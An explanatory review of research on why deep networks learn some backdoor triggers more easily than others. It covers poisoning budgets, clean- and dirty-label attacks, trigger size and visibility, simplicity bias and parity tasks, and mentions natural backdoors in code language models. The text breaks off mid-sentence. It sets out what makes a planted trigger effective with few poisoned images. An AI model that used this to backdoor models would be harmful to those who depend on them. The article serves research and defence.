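# Why deep networks learn some backdoor triggers more readily than others

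## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean for one to be hard to learn?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small number of training examples. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the answer the attacker chose whenever the trigger appears. This is a form of data poisoning, the general term for corrupting a training set. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, deep neural networks (models built from many layers of adjustable numbers) that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

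Networks learn some triggers much better than others. Trained on the same number of altered images, a network may give the attacker's answer almost every time it sees one pattern, yet barely respond to another that is at least as visible. Researchers have made opposite assumptions about which triggers are hard to learn, and some of the confusion arises because "hard" can mean several things.

### From the training set to a triggered picture

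Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, the field's standard small benchmark, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of 5,000. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) illustrates the basic attack on this dataset with an attacker who wants the model to answer "bird". The attacker takes a few pictures of other things, such as trucks, puts a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird".

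Training then runs as usual. The network predicts a label for each picture, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. A truck labelled "bird" produces a high loss, because nothing about the truck supports the label. The mislabelled pictures have only the corner pattern in common, so linking the pattern to "bird" lowers the loss on all of them at once. After training, the network still labels a new picture of a horse "horse", but it labels the same picture "bird" when the corner pattern is added. Gu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2017, and when Turner and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10, 75 altered images were enough for it to work.

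"Bird" here is the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to any input that carries the trigger. The example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker puts the trigger on pictures from other classes and relabels them. In a clean-label attack, only pictures that already belong to the target class receive the trigger, so every label stays correct and a person who checks the data finds no truck labeled "bird". The drawback for the attacker is that the network can classify a real bird with a pattern in the corner using either the trigger or the class features, the natural content (wings, a beak) that already supports the label. Turner and colleagues found that their corner pattern mostly failed under this restriction.

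### What the experiments measure

The main yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In symbols, with f for the model, T for the operation that adds the trigger, and t for the target class, it is

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image and y its true class. The condition y ≠ t matters. Some definitions leave it out, among them the one in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which counts all triggered test inputs. With ten classes of equal size, a trigger that did nothing at all would then score close to 10%, simply because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway.

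Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. A successful backdoor leaves it roughly unchanged. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a clean-label trigger that alternates lighter and darker pixels across the whole picture. It reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 94.14% for an unpoisoned network and 94.55% for a poisoned one, so nobody would notice the backdoor from ordinary test scores.

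Trigger strength is the size of the change that the trigger makes, usually given as the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. At a strength of 10/255, no pixel changes by more than about 4% of its range. This measure doesn't depend on how many pixels change. A 3-by-3 corner pattern changes 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a full-image pattern can change all of them, so two triggers of equal strength can differ greatly in the total change they make.

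The remaining quantity, the poison fraction, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. It causes the most confusion because researchers sometimes divide by the whole training set and sometimes by the target class alone. Twenty images are 0.04% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images but 0.4% of a class of 5,000. The gap widens with more classes, as the budgets Yang and colleagues used on four datasets show. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 images each, CelebA-8 sorts faces into eight classes, and IN-100 takes 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

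| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of whole training set | Share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 of 162,770 | 0.0123% | 0.0434% |
| IN-100 | 520 of 129,395 | 0.402% | 40% |

A poisoning rate can look small or large depending on whether it is a share of the whole training set or of the target class. The IN-100 attack alters 0.4% of the training images but 40% of those in its target class. Some papers give both figures. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger, states its budget as 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. Turner and colleagues use one base for their clean-label experiments and the other for the dirty-label attack, so the same 75 images appear as 1.5% in one place and 0.15% in another. Unlike a dirty-label attack, a clean-label attack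 can never alter more than 10% of CIFAR-10 or 1% of CIFAR-100, because it alters only images in the target class.

### Three things "hard to learn" can mean

Learnability, in the broad sense, is how readily a network learns to associate a trigger with the target class. There are at least three ways to measure it.

One way to compare triggers is to fix the budget and measure the ASR. Yang and colleagues did this with clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing each 20 images and a strength of 10/255. Their checkerboard reached an ASR of 95.72%, a pattern of sinusoidal stripes known as SIG reached 0.36%, and the trigger from *Narcissus* reached 0.53%. Networks can apparently learn the *Narcissus* trigger under other conditions, since *Narcissus* reported a highly effective attack at 0.05% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 would be 25 images. Five more images seem unlikely to explain the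 gap. The cap on strength, or some other difference between the two set-ups, is a more likely cause. A low ASR therefore depends on the number of images, the strength and the training recipe as well as the pattern.

Alternatively, one can fix the ASR and measure how many poisoned examples are needed to reach it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) plotted the ASR of six attacks on CIFAR-10 against the poison fraction. Four reached nearly 100% once 0.5% of the whole training set carried the trigger, while the other two needed more or never got there. This measure works better when ASR rises steeply with the number of poisoned examples, as it sometimes does. On IN-100, Yang and colleagues increased the poisoned images from 460 to 520 and the checkerboard trigger's ASR rose from 59.23% to 83.76%, so an experimenter who tested only 460 would have rated the trigger as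 middling.

The count also depends on the network. Twenty checkerboard images gave 95.72% on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, which scans a picture with small local filters. On ViT-Small, a transformer that processes the picture as a set of patches, the same twenty gave 35.77%, and a hundred gave only 53.58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers trained from scratch need more data than CIFAR-10 supplies, for the ordinary task as well as for the trigger. If they are right, the trigger looks hard to learn partly because the network is learning everything poorly.

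The third measure is speed, meaning how early in training the network responds to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) tracked the loss on triggered test images and found that larger triggers and larger poison fractions made learning faster, especially in complex classifiers. Heavily regularised classifiers, which are held to simpler solutions during training, generally learned backdoors slowly. Li and colleagues instead tracked the loss on poisoned training examples and found that it fell faster than the loss on clean ones.

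These measures can conflict for the same trigger. A network may learn a pattern late in training but respond to it every time by the end, so the trigger is slow to learn but easy as measured by ASR. The reverse can happen in a clean-label attack, where the loss on a poisoned picture of a bird may fall quickly because the network has learned to recognize birds without using the trigger, while ASR stays near zero.

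A trigger's success rate also depends on its strength at test time, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the trigger was hard to learn. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 images with a checkerboard of strength 4/255. With the same training, the trigger worked on 37.47% of test images at that strength and on 95.92% at 10/255. The network had evidently learned the link, but the weaker checkerboard was often too faint to overcome the rest of the picture.

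A more formal measure comes from Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They treat a trigger as one feature among many in the data and ask what one more example of it is worth. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, when k other training examples have it too. (The output is a margin: how far the score for the given label exceeds the others.) The strength of the feature at k is then

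s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

This is the slope of a learning curve plotted against the number of examples instead of time, and it is unrelated to the trigger's pixel strength. The slope was estimated for a small red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10 images, with their labels changed, by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. It stayed positive throughout for the poisoned images.

In another experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, and the slope was essentially zero even though the trigger worked. Random subsets with half the data still contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more changed nothing. When they shrank the subsets to 30% of the data, the strength reappeared. A very easy trigger can thus seem to have no strength if the subsets already contain enough poisoned examples for the network to learn it.

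### The response of an unpoisoned model

An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline from networks trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard on unpoisoned networks, where it sent at most 5.20% of test images to the target class, and less than 0.1% on three of the four datasets. Nearly all of the 95.72% ASR therefore came from the poisoning.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) sorts triggers by their effect on a clean classifier. Positive triggers push an image towards the target class, neutral ones leave the prediction unchanged, and negative ones push the image away from that class. Most backdoor triggers are neutral. A positive trigger has a higher success rate before any poisoning, so its final rate partly reflects the clean classifier's existing response to the pattern. If a positive trigger moves 60%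 of images to the target class before poisoning and 90% afterwards, poisoning has added 30 points. The network has learned much more about a neutral trigger that rises from 1% to 80%, despite its lower final rate.

Some objects can change a classifier's prediction without any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues show that pasting a tennis ball into a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers shifted predictions for CIFAR-10 images towards "deer". Their definition of an effective backdoor accounts for this by requiring a large difference g(p) − g(0), where p is the number of poisoned examples, rather than just a large g(p).

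### Easy by assumption, hard by assumption

"Hard-to-learn trigger" has no settled definition, and the phrase "hard to learn" tends to describe the images instead. Turner and colleagues write of "hard-to-learn samples" and call the trigger the easier of the two to learn. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) likewise looks for samples in the target class that a network struggles to classify, and finds that a trigger placed on them succeeds more often.

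In 2021, Li and colleagues argued that for a backdoor attack to work, "the trigger(s) should be easily learnable by the model", since otherwise the attack would fail or need a much higher poison fraction. They built a defence on that premise. Two years later, Khaddaj and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, in the sense of s(k) above. They argued partly from calculus that if the output on triggered images is low with no poisoned examples and high with p of them, it must climb steeply somewhere in between. This is sound, but it doesn't show that the climb is steeper than that of every natural feature. That remains an assumption, which they tested by experiment.

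Both arguments start from attacks that succeed. The opposite assumption comes mostly from people who were trying to make a constrained attack succeed or to explain why one had failed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reported that techniques that work with corrupted labels do not carry over to correct ones. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of trigger properties, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) assume that a small poison fraction makes a backdoor harder to embed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used worn objects as triggers for face recognition and examined why earrings failed. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger with correct labels has to compete with the class features, so it must produce a distinctive shift that is the same in every poisoned image.

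That last condition is relevant to triggers that vary from image to image, though the evidence about them is limited. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) calls such triggers more complicated, but its argument concerns defences, many of which rely on all poisoned images sharing a single pattern. Evading such a defence does not show whether a trigger is hard for a network to learn.

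The two camps seem to disagree more than they do because they poison different amounts of training data. The papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed poisoned between 0.5% and 50% of the training set. A network that needs 2,000 poisoned examples to learn a pattern will learn it easily at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

Both assumptions can also be true of a single trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues tested theirs by comparing the trigger only with features that occur in equally many training images. Strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly in seven of eight experiments (the exception had too many poisoned examples). One of the seven was a clean-label attack that barely worked, since adding its trigger to test images lowered accuracy only from 86.89% to 75.58%. That trigger was apparently stronger than any equally rare natural feature, but in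 a clean-label attack it competes with the class features, which appear in thousands of images.

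## Do networks learn simple triggers more readily than complex ones?

Researchers who expect triggers to be easy to learn usually reason that triggers are simple and that networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on simple predictive features before complex ones. This bias explains how a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well by using the background, because most pictures of waterbirds contain water, but then get a duck on a lawn wrong. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the network is meant to learn.

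A backdoor trigger is in effect a shortcut planted by an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. Experiments on shortcuts are therefore relevant to triggers even when they involve no attack, and they show that networks favour simple features, sometimes to an extreme degree. But a pattern that looks complicated to a person can still be simple for a network.

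### How far networks go for a simple feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature alone allows. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis, an arrangement called a 5-slab, the boundary needs four. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the 5-slab is more complex.

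They then built examples from 50 numerical features, one simple in this sense and the other 49 all 5-slabs. Any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features together made no difference to its predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples once the simple feature was removed.

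Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images, placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with an automobile and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the vehicles had no effect on any of them, although one, GoogLeNet, can reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. This set-up is fairly close to a backdoor because a simple mark appears next to natural content that supports the same label.

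The preference for simple features can even reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones (7-slabs) always did. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple feature, so they misclassified about 5% of test examples, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Shah and colleagues note that other variants of the training method might do better.

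The first steps of training are part of the explanation. In a 3-slab feature, one class sits at 0 and the other is split between −1 and +1. Increasing the weight on this feature helps the examples at +1 and hurts those at −1, so training initially pushes the weight very little in either direction. Training pushes the weight on a simple feature in a consistent direction from the first step. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the simple feature end up larger than those on the 3-slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, while the 3-slab's weights hardly move from their initial values.

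### How well a feature predicts and how easily a network can extract it

Counting boundary pieces works for slabs but not for photographs, where nobody can write down the boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser idea, distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it).

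Their experiments vary the two independently. Each example begins as two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. The sign of each number agrees with the label with a chosen probability, and this probability is the feature's predictivity. The network never sees the two numbers directly. It sees a vector of 100 values,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions and the α's set how large each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it any better at predicting the label. Since the two features are correlated, even a perfect classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues counted as bias only the reliance beyond what the best possible classifier would show.

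When two features each predicted 90% of labels, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured this shortcut feature even when it was the worse predictor. The bias was clear when the shortcut had 64 times the amplification and 85% predictivity, and it grew as the networks got deeper. Networks without a nonlinearity between their layers were much less biased.

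A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a rule for which feature wins. With the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0,

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time μ is about 1.28, and at 85% it is about 1.04, so an amplification of around 1.24 should be enough for the worse predictor to win. The derivation uses several approximations, and the rule gives only the direction of the bias. A network just past that point might show almost none.

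Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In the waterbirds task, they kept the bird 99% reliable as a predictor of the label and gradually made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

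Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which approximates networks with simpler kernel methods, found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the label rose. An experimenter can set α by hand in synthetic data, but in a real dataset must infer availability from what a network learns, which also depends on predictivity.

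Dirty-label attacks largely avoid this problem. Every training image that the attacker stamps with the trigger has the target label, so among those images a corner square and a patch of noise both predict that label perfectly. If one gives a higher ASR than the other at the same budget, the reason is probably availability, provided that neither pattern appears by chance in clean images.

The digit in the stacked pictures appears in every training example, whereas a backdoor trigger may appear in one in a thousand. Learning the trigger therefore reduces the network's loss only on the few poisoned pictures. We can use simplicity bias to predict which of two features a network will use when both are available on the same examples, but not how many examples it needs to learn a rare feature.

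### When more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring the number of examples into the account. They treat learning as a way of compressing labels. Imagine sending somebody the labels for a set of pictures that they already have. One way is to send a model and then whatever extra information they need to correct its predictions. The total length of the message, in bits, is

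J = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of a description of the model p, and the sum adds up the cost of each label y given its picture x. A label that the model considers likely costs little, and a surprising one costs a lot. The sender pays for the model only once, but pays for labels in proportion to their number.

With few examples, a crude but short model therefore gives the shortest message, and with many examples it pays to send a longer and more accurate one. If the simple model has length L₁ and costs D₁ bits per label on average, and the complex one has length L₂ and costs D₂, they break even at

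N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

examples. To take invented numbers, suppose a shortcut needs 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to pay per label, while the proper feature needs 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut wins up to 2,500 examples and loses beyond that.

Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature carried information, and adding up the extra loss on new examples before the network had settled. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. The account uses measurements of features learned separately to predict what happens when they compete. That prediction keeps it from being merely circular, even though it defines simplicity by ease of learning and then uses simplicity to explain ease of learning.

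In the test, networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. They could use the digit's shape, a colour correlated with the label, or a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. In one version, networks with little data used the colour and switched to the shape as the data grew. In another, they used the shape first and switched to the watermarks only later, although the watermarks predicted the label better. Making the colour less reliable made the switch from colour to shape happen earlier, and enlarging the bank of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermarks.

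Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory is less accurate about how the switch happens. It assumes that a model uses one feature at a time and therefore predicts a sudden change, but real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features in between. Real tasks, with many partly predictive features, would presumably be messier still.

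The watermarks resemble triggers, being small, arbitrary and always in the same place, and yet the networks learned them last. Their size was not what made them hard. A network had to memorise many different patterns to benefit from them, whereas an attacker who uses one fixed trigger asks the network to memorise only one. (Triggers that differ from image to image may be closer to the watermark case, unless they have something in common.)

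Marty and colleagues' accounting suggests how many poisoned examples a dirty-label trigger should need, although they did not study backdoors. Suppose that a network without the backdoor gives a picture of a truck a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a bird. Encoding the false label "bird" then takes about 10 bits, and encoding 75 such labels takes about 750. A rule that links the trigger to "bird" would save nearly all of those bits, so it reduces the total number of bits if it takes fewer than 750 to describe. A trigger that takes twice as many bits to describe would need about twice as many poisoned pictures. The saving depends on the number of pictures with the trigger, not the size of the rest of the training set, and it is much smaller when the labels are already correct. This is only a rough guide, partly because a network can also memorise the poisoned pictures one by one.

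### A large trigger can contain an easy part

The evidence so far concerns features that experimenters designed to be simple or complex. Even when a trigger spreads over a whole picture and looks complex, a network might learn it from some easier part. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the model's output.

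The method starts with a trained model f and a picture x. It places a mask m over the picture, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a random colour δ. The masked picture is

x_cp = x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. An optimiser then adjusts the mask to minimise

‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m).

The first term penalises any change in the model's output. The second penalises the mask's total size, so pixels that don't affect the output tend to be removed. The last term, total variation (TV), penalises ragged masks. The weights α and β set the balance between the three. The random colour changes at every step of the search so that a removed pixel isn't mistaken for a black pixel that matters.

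Huang and colleagues applied this method to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 under eleven different attacks, with 5% of the training set (2,500 pictures) poisoned. The mask kept a large area on and around the object in clean pictures, but much less in poisoned ones. In the three attacks that used small patches or scattered pixels, the mask recovered the trigger itself. The other eight changed the whole picture, for instance by adding stripes (SIG), applying a photo filter, or warping the image slightly (WaNet). Even in these cases the mask kept only scattered pixels that had little to do with the object, so the networks apparently used only a small part of the trigger and not the real content.

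A small mask on a trained network doesn't prove that the network could have learned the backdoor from that small part of the trigger alone, so Huang and colleagues poisoned the training data again with simplified triggers. They kept the trigger wherever the mask exceeded a low threshold and restored the clean pixels everywhere else. For the eight attacks that alter the whole picture, this cut the altered area from 100% to about 40%. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them with the full triggers.

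Networks trained on only part of a trigger responded to the whole trigger at test time about as well as networks trained on all of it. The attack success rate hardly fell for any of the attacks, and it rose slightly for SIG, WaNet and FC. More than half of the altered area therefore contributed little or nothing to learning, so a trigger that takes a long time to describe pixel by pixel may give the network a much shorter rule to learn.

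The experiment is limited as evidence about learnability. It used 2,500 poisoned pictures, more than most of the original attacks needed, since they still reached an ASR of 90% or more at 1% of the training set. A part of the trigger that suffices with 2,500 examples might not suffice with 20. A reduced area of 40% is also still large, at around 410 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The experiment shows that the rest of the trigger was unnecessary with this many poisoned pictures, but not that the remaining part was simple in either Shah and colleagues' sense or Marty and colleagues' sense. Huang and colleagues offer the simplicity of backdoor correlations as a conjecture to explain the small masks.

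There is separate evidence that a network doesn't store the attacker's pattern exactly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that patterns other than the original trigger can also activate a backdoor, because they move a picture into the same region of the model's internal feature space. Those patterns were found by searching models that already had the backdoor, so they are better evidence of what a network has learned than of how easily it learned it. But both findings indicate that the pattern an attacker designs and the feature a network learns can be quite different, so judging a trigger's complexity by looking at it is unreliable.

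### Is the trigger the strongest feature in the data?

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. This is a claim about the slope s(k), the gain from one more example, and it doesn't follow from the findings above. They argue that if an attack violates the assumption, some other feature in the data would make a more effective trigger.

This is true, but it's a weak objection to such an attack, because attackers don't need the best possible trigger. They may want a faint one, or one that a person can wear, and accept a pattern weaker than some natural feature as long as it works.

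Their other argument, that the output must climb steeply somewhere between zero and p poisoned examples, depends on the size of the budget. Added up over all the poisoned examples, the slopes have to equal the total rise,

s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0),

so the average slope is the total rise divided by p. If the output margin rises by 10 units in total and the attacker used 20 pictures, the average slope is 0.5 per picture, and it is hard to imagine many natural features that do as much with so few examples. If the attacker used 2,500 pictures, the average is 0.004. The slope must still reach at least the average somewhere, but that is now a very weak requirement. The argument is most convincing for attacks with small budgets and loses most of its force at the budgets common in older experiments.

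Some natural features behave like triggers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for them in language models that process computer code. The models were trained on clean data, but in many of the 44 scenarios examined, certain ordinary tokens, such as variable names that happened to occur with one label, could push predictions towards that label. These natural backdoors were less effective than injected ones. That fits the assumption that a planted trigger is stronger than the natural features it competes with, but the result is about code and compares typical cases, so a weak planted trigger might still be weaker than a strong natural shortcut in the same dataset.

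A trigger can also be strong without being easy to learn. Suppose a network does not respond to a pattern until it has seen 1,000 examples, then learns it almost at once. The slope is zero up to that point and very steep around it, so the pattern could count as the strongest feature in the data when 1,000 examples carry it. It is still hard to learn, because the network needs so many examples. Whether any trigger behaves this way depends on how the network discovers it, and in particular on whether part of the pattern is useful before the network has found the rest.

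### Patterns whose parts carry no information

The best-studied patterns of this kind are parities. In a parity of three pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1), the label is "target" when an odd number of them are bright.

| A | B | C | Bright pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | target |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | target |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | other |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | target |
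| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | other |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | other |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | target |

If all eight rows are equally common, pixel A alone doesn't help predict the label, because it is bright in four rows and two of them have the label "target". The same is true of B and C. Pairs of pixels don't help either. For example, A and B are both bright in two rows, one with each label. All three pixels together determine the label completely.

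Networks usually learn by gradual improvement. A network that gives some weight to one useful pixel makes slightly fewer errors, and this guides the next training step. A parity provides no such guidance, since a network that has found two of the three pixels does no better than one that has found none. With only three pixels there is little to search through, but the number of possible sets grows quickly as pixels are added. If the label depends on an unknown 8 of 16 pixels, there are 12,870 possible sets. For 11 of 22, there are 705,432.

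Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a small transformer on such tasks. An MLP is the plainest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The inputs were strings of d random bits, and the label was the parity of half of them. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks learned the rule reliably up to d = 16. With ten times more data, the MLP learned it reliably up to d = 22.

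The transformer did worse with more data. When it trained for 10,000 steps on a new random batch at each step, instead of on a fixed training set, it failed on anything longer than 10 bits. The table gives its accuracy for d = 18 (guessing gives 50%), first with a fixed number of steps and then with a number proportional to the amount of data.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
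|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the network memorised 2,400 strings without finding the rule, and it could not fit the training data when given 80,000. It learned the rule perfectly from the 80,000 examples when trained for ten times as many steps, so the earlier failure came from slow training rather than an inability to represent the rule. Too few training steps can make a pattern look impossible to learn, just as too few examples can. (At 8,000 examples the two schedules should be identical, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% gives some idea of the noise.)

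Paren also added noise by flipping the labels of some examples. The transformer performed better than the MLP, which tended to memorise the wrong labels, but it performed worse as the strings got longer. Paren notes that this isn't a fair comparison of the architectures, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two models differed in learning rate and regularisation.

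In a further experiment, each input contained five short, easy parities that agreed with the label 60% of the time and one longer, harder parity that always did. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they failed to use the reliable parity properly once it reached 10 bits. More data helped the MLP and often hurt the transformer. With only two competing features, both kinds of network learned to use the better one in every case from 80,000 examples upwards, with the transformer's training steps increased to match. This is less extreme than what Shah and colleagues found, and is roughly what we would expect from the compression account.

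An easy shortcut can even help a network learn a parity rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer in half of the training examples, no better than chance, none of the 30 networks with two layers and two attention heads learned the full rule. When it gave the right answer in 90% of them, 23 of 30 did. The same change reduced the number of one-layer, one-head networks that learned the rule from 10 of 30 to none.

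Chou and Hoang think that the larger networks learn the shortcut first. The examples that fit it then produce almost no loss and stop affecting training, so the remaining 10% dominate it. In the two-layer networks, the gradient (the signal that changes the weights) from these exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the majority at the end of training. Chou and Hoang measured this difference but did not test the effect of changing it, so their explanation is still tentative. Something similar may happen in a dirty-label attack, since the poisoned pictures are also a small minority that the network gets wrong once it has learned the main task.

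These parity results all come from artificial tasks, and none of the experiments involved planting a backdoor. They also don't show how networks learn from photographs. The bits in Paren's strings are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. That difference could matter a lot. Paren's review of the theory cites 2020 work by Daniely and Malach showing that networks can learn parities when the inputs are not uniformly random.

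An ordinary trigger is almost the opposite of a parity, because the attacker changes the same pixels in the same way each time. Each changed pixel is therefore some evidence for the target class, and a network that has found a few of them already makes fewer errors. This redundancy is probably why Huang and colleagues could remove more than half of a trigger's area without making it much less effective. A parity would also make a poor trigger because, if the pixels it depends on are independent of one another and bright about half of the time, about half of all unaltered pictures will satisfy it by chance.

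## Do a trigger's colour, texture, size and position matter?

If each changed pixel gives a network some evidence for the target class, a large patch should be easier to learn than a small one. Experiments mostly confirm this, at least when the patches are equally visible. Colour and position can also matter a great deal, but the best colour and position vary between datasets.

Abad and colleagues compared plain square triggers of different sizes, positions and colours in dirty-label attacks. The square's side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the picture's side. It sat in one of the four corners or in the middle, and was black, white or a randomly chosen green. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the whole training set. They tested these settings on three datasets (the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs) and four convolutional networks (AlexNet,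 GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). They trained each combination five times.

They report 11,120 backdoored models, 320 of which had triggers more elaborate than a square. This total seems to include models with green squares on MNIST, which they say they left out because the digits are greyscale, so the true number may be 9,920.

Abad and colleagues used transfer learning, starting with networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Except with AlexNet, they froze most of the weights and retrained only the last layer and some layers that rescale signals inside the network. A network trained this way can do little more than recombine the features it already has. If none of those features responds to a small black square, the network will have trouble learning the trigger however many examples it is trained on.

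### Size, visibility and the number of poisoned pictures

Small increases in size often turned a failed backdoor into a successful one. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a black square in the bottom right corner, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to more than 90% when the side grew from 6% to 8%. AlexNet stayed at around 10% on MNIST with the two smaller sizes but reached as much as 80% with the largest. (Their ASR includes pictures from the target class, so 10% here means no backdoor at all.)

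They conclude that size matters more than the poison fraction. The comparison is reasonably fair, because doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, and the poison fraction also varied fourfold. But the effect of each depends on the other. Poisoning more pictures could raise the ASR greatly with the smallest squares, but made almost no difference with the largest, probably in part because the ASR was already close to its maximum. The ranking might not hold at much smaller poison fractions.

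A large trigger can be hard to learn if it is faint. Abad and colleagues also tested two faint triggers that cover the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly, and SSBA adds a pattern that differs from picture to picture. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the best ASR was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, against 99% for the squares. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. These triggers differ from a square in more than visibility, so faintness may not explain the whole gap.

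A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why size and visibility might have similar effects. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If w stands for the weights and δ for the change that the trigger makes to the picture, the trigger raises the score by w · δ. To raise it by some amount m, the weights must have a length of at least

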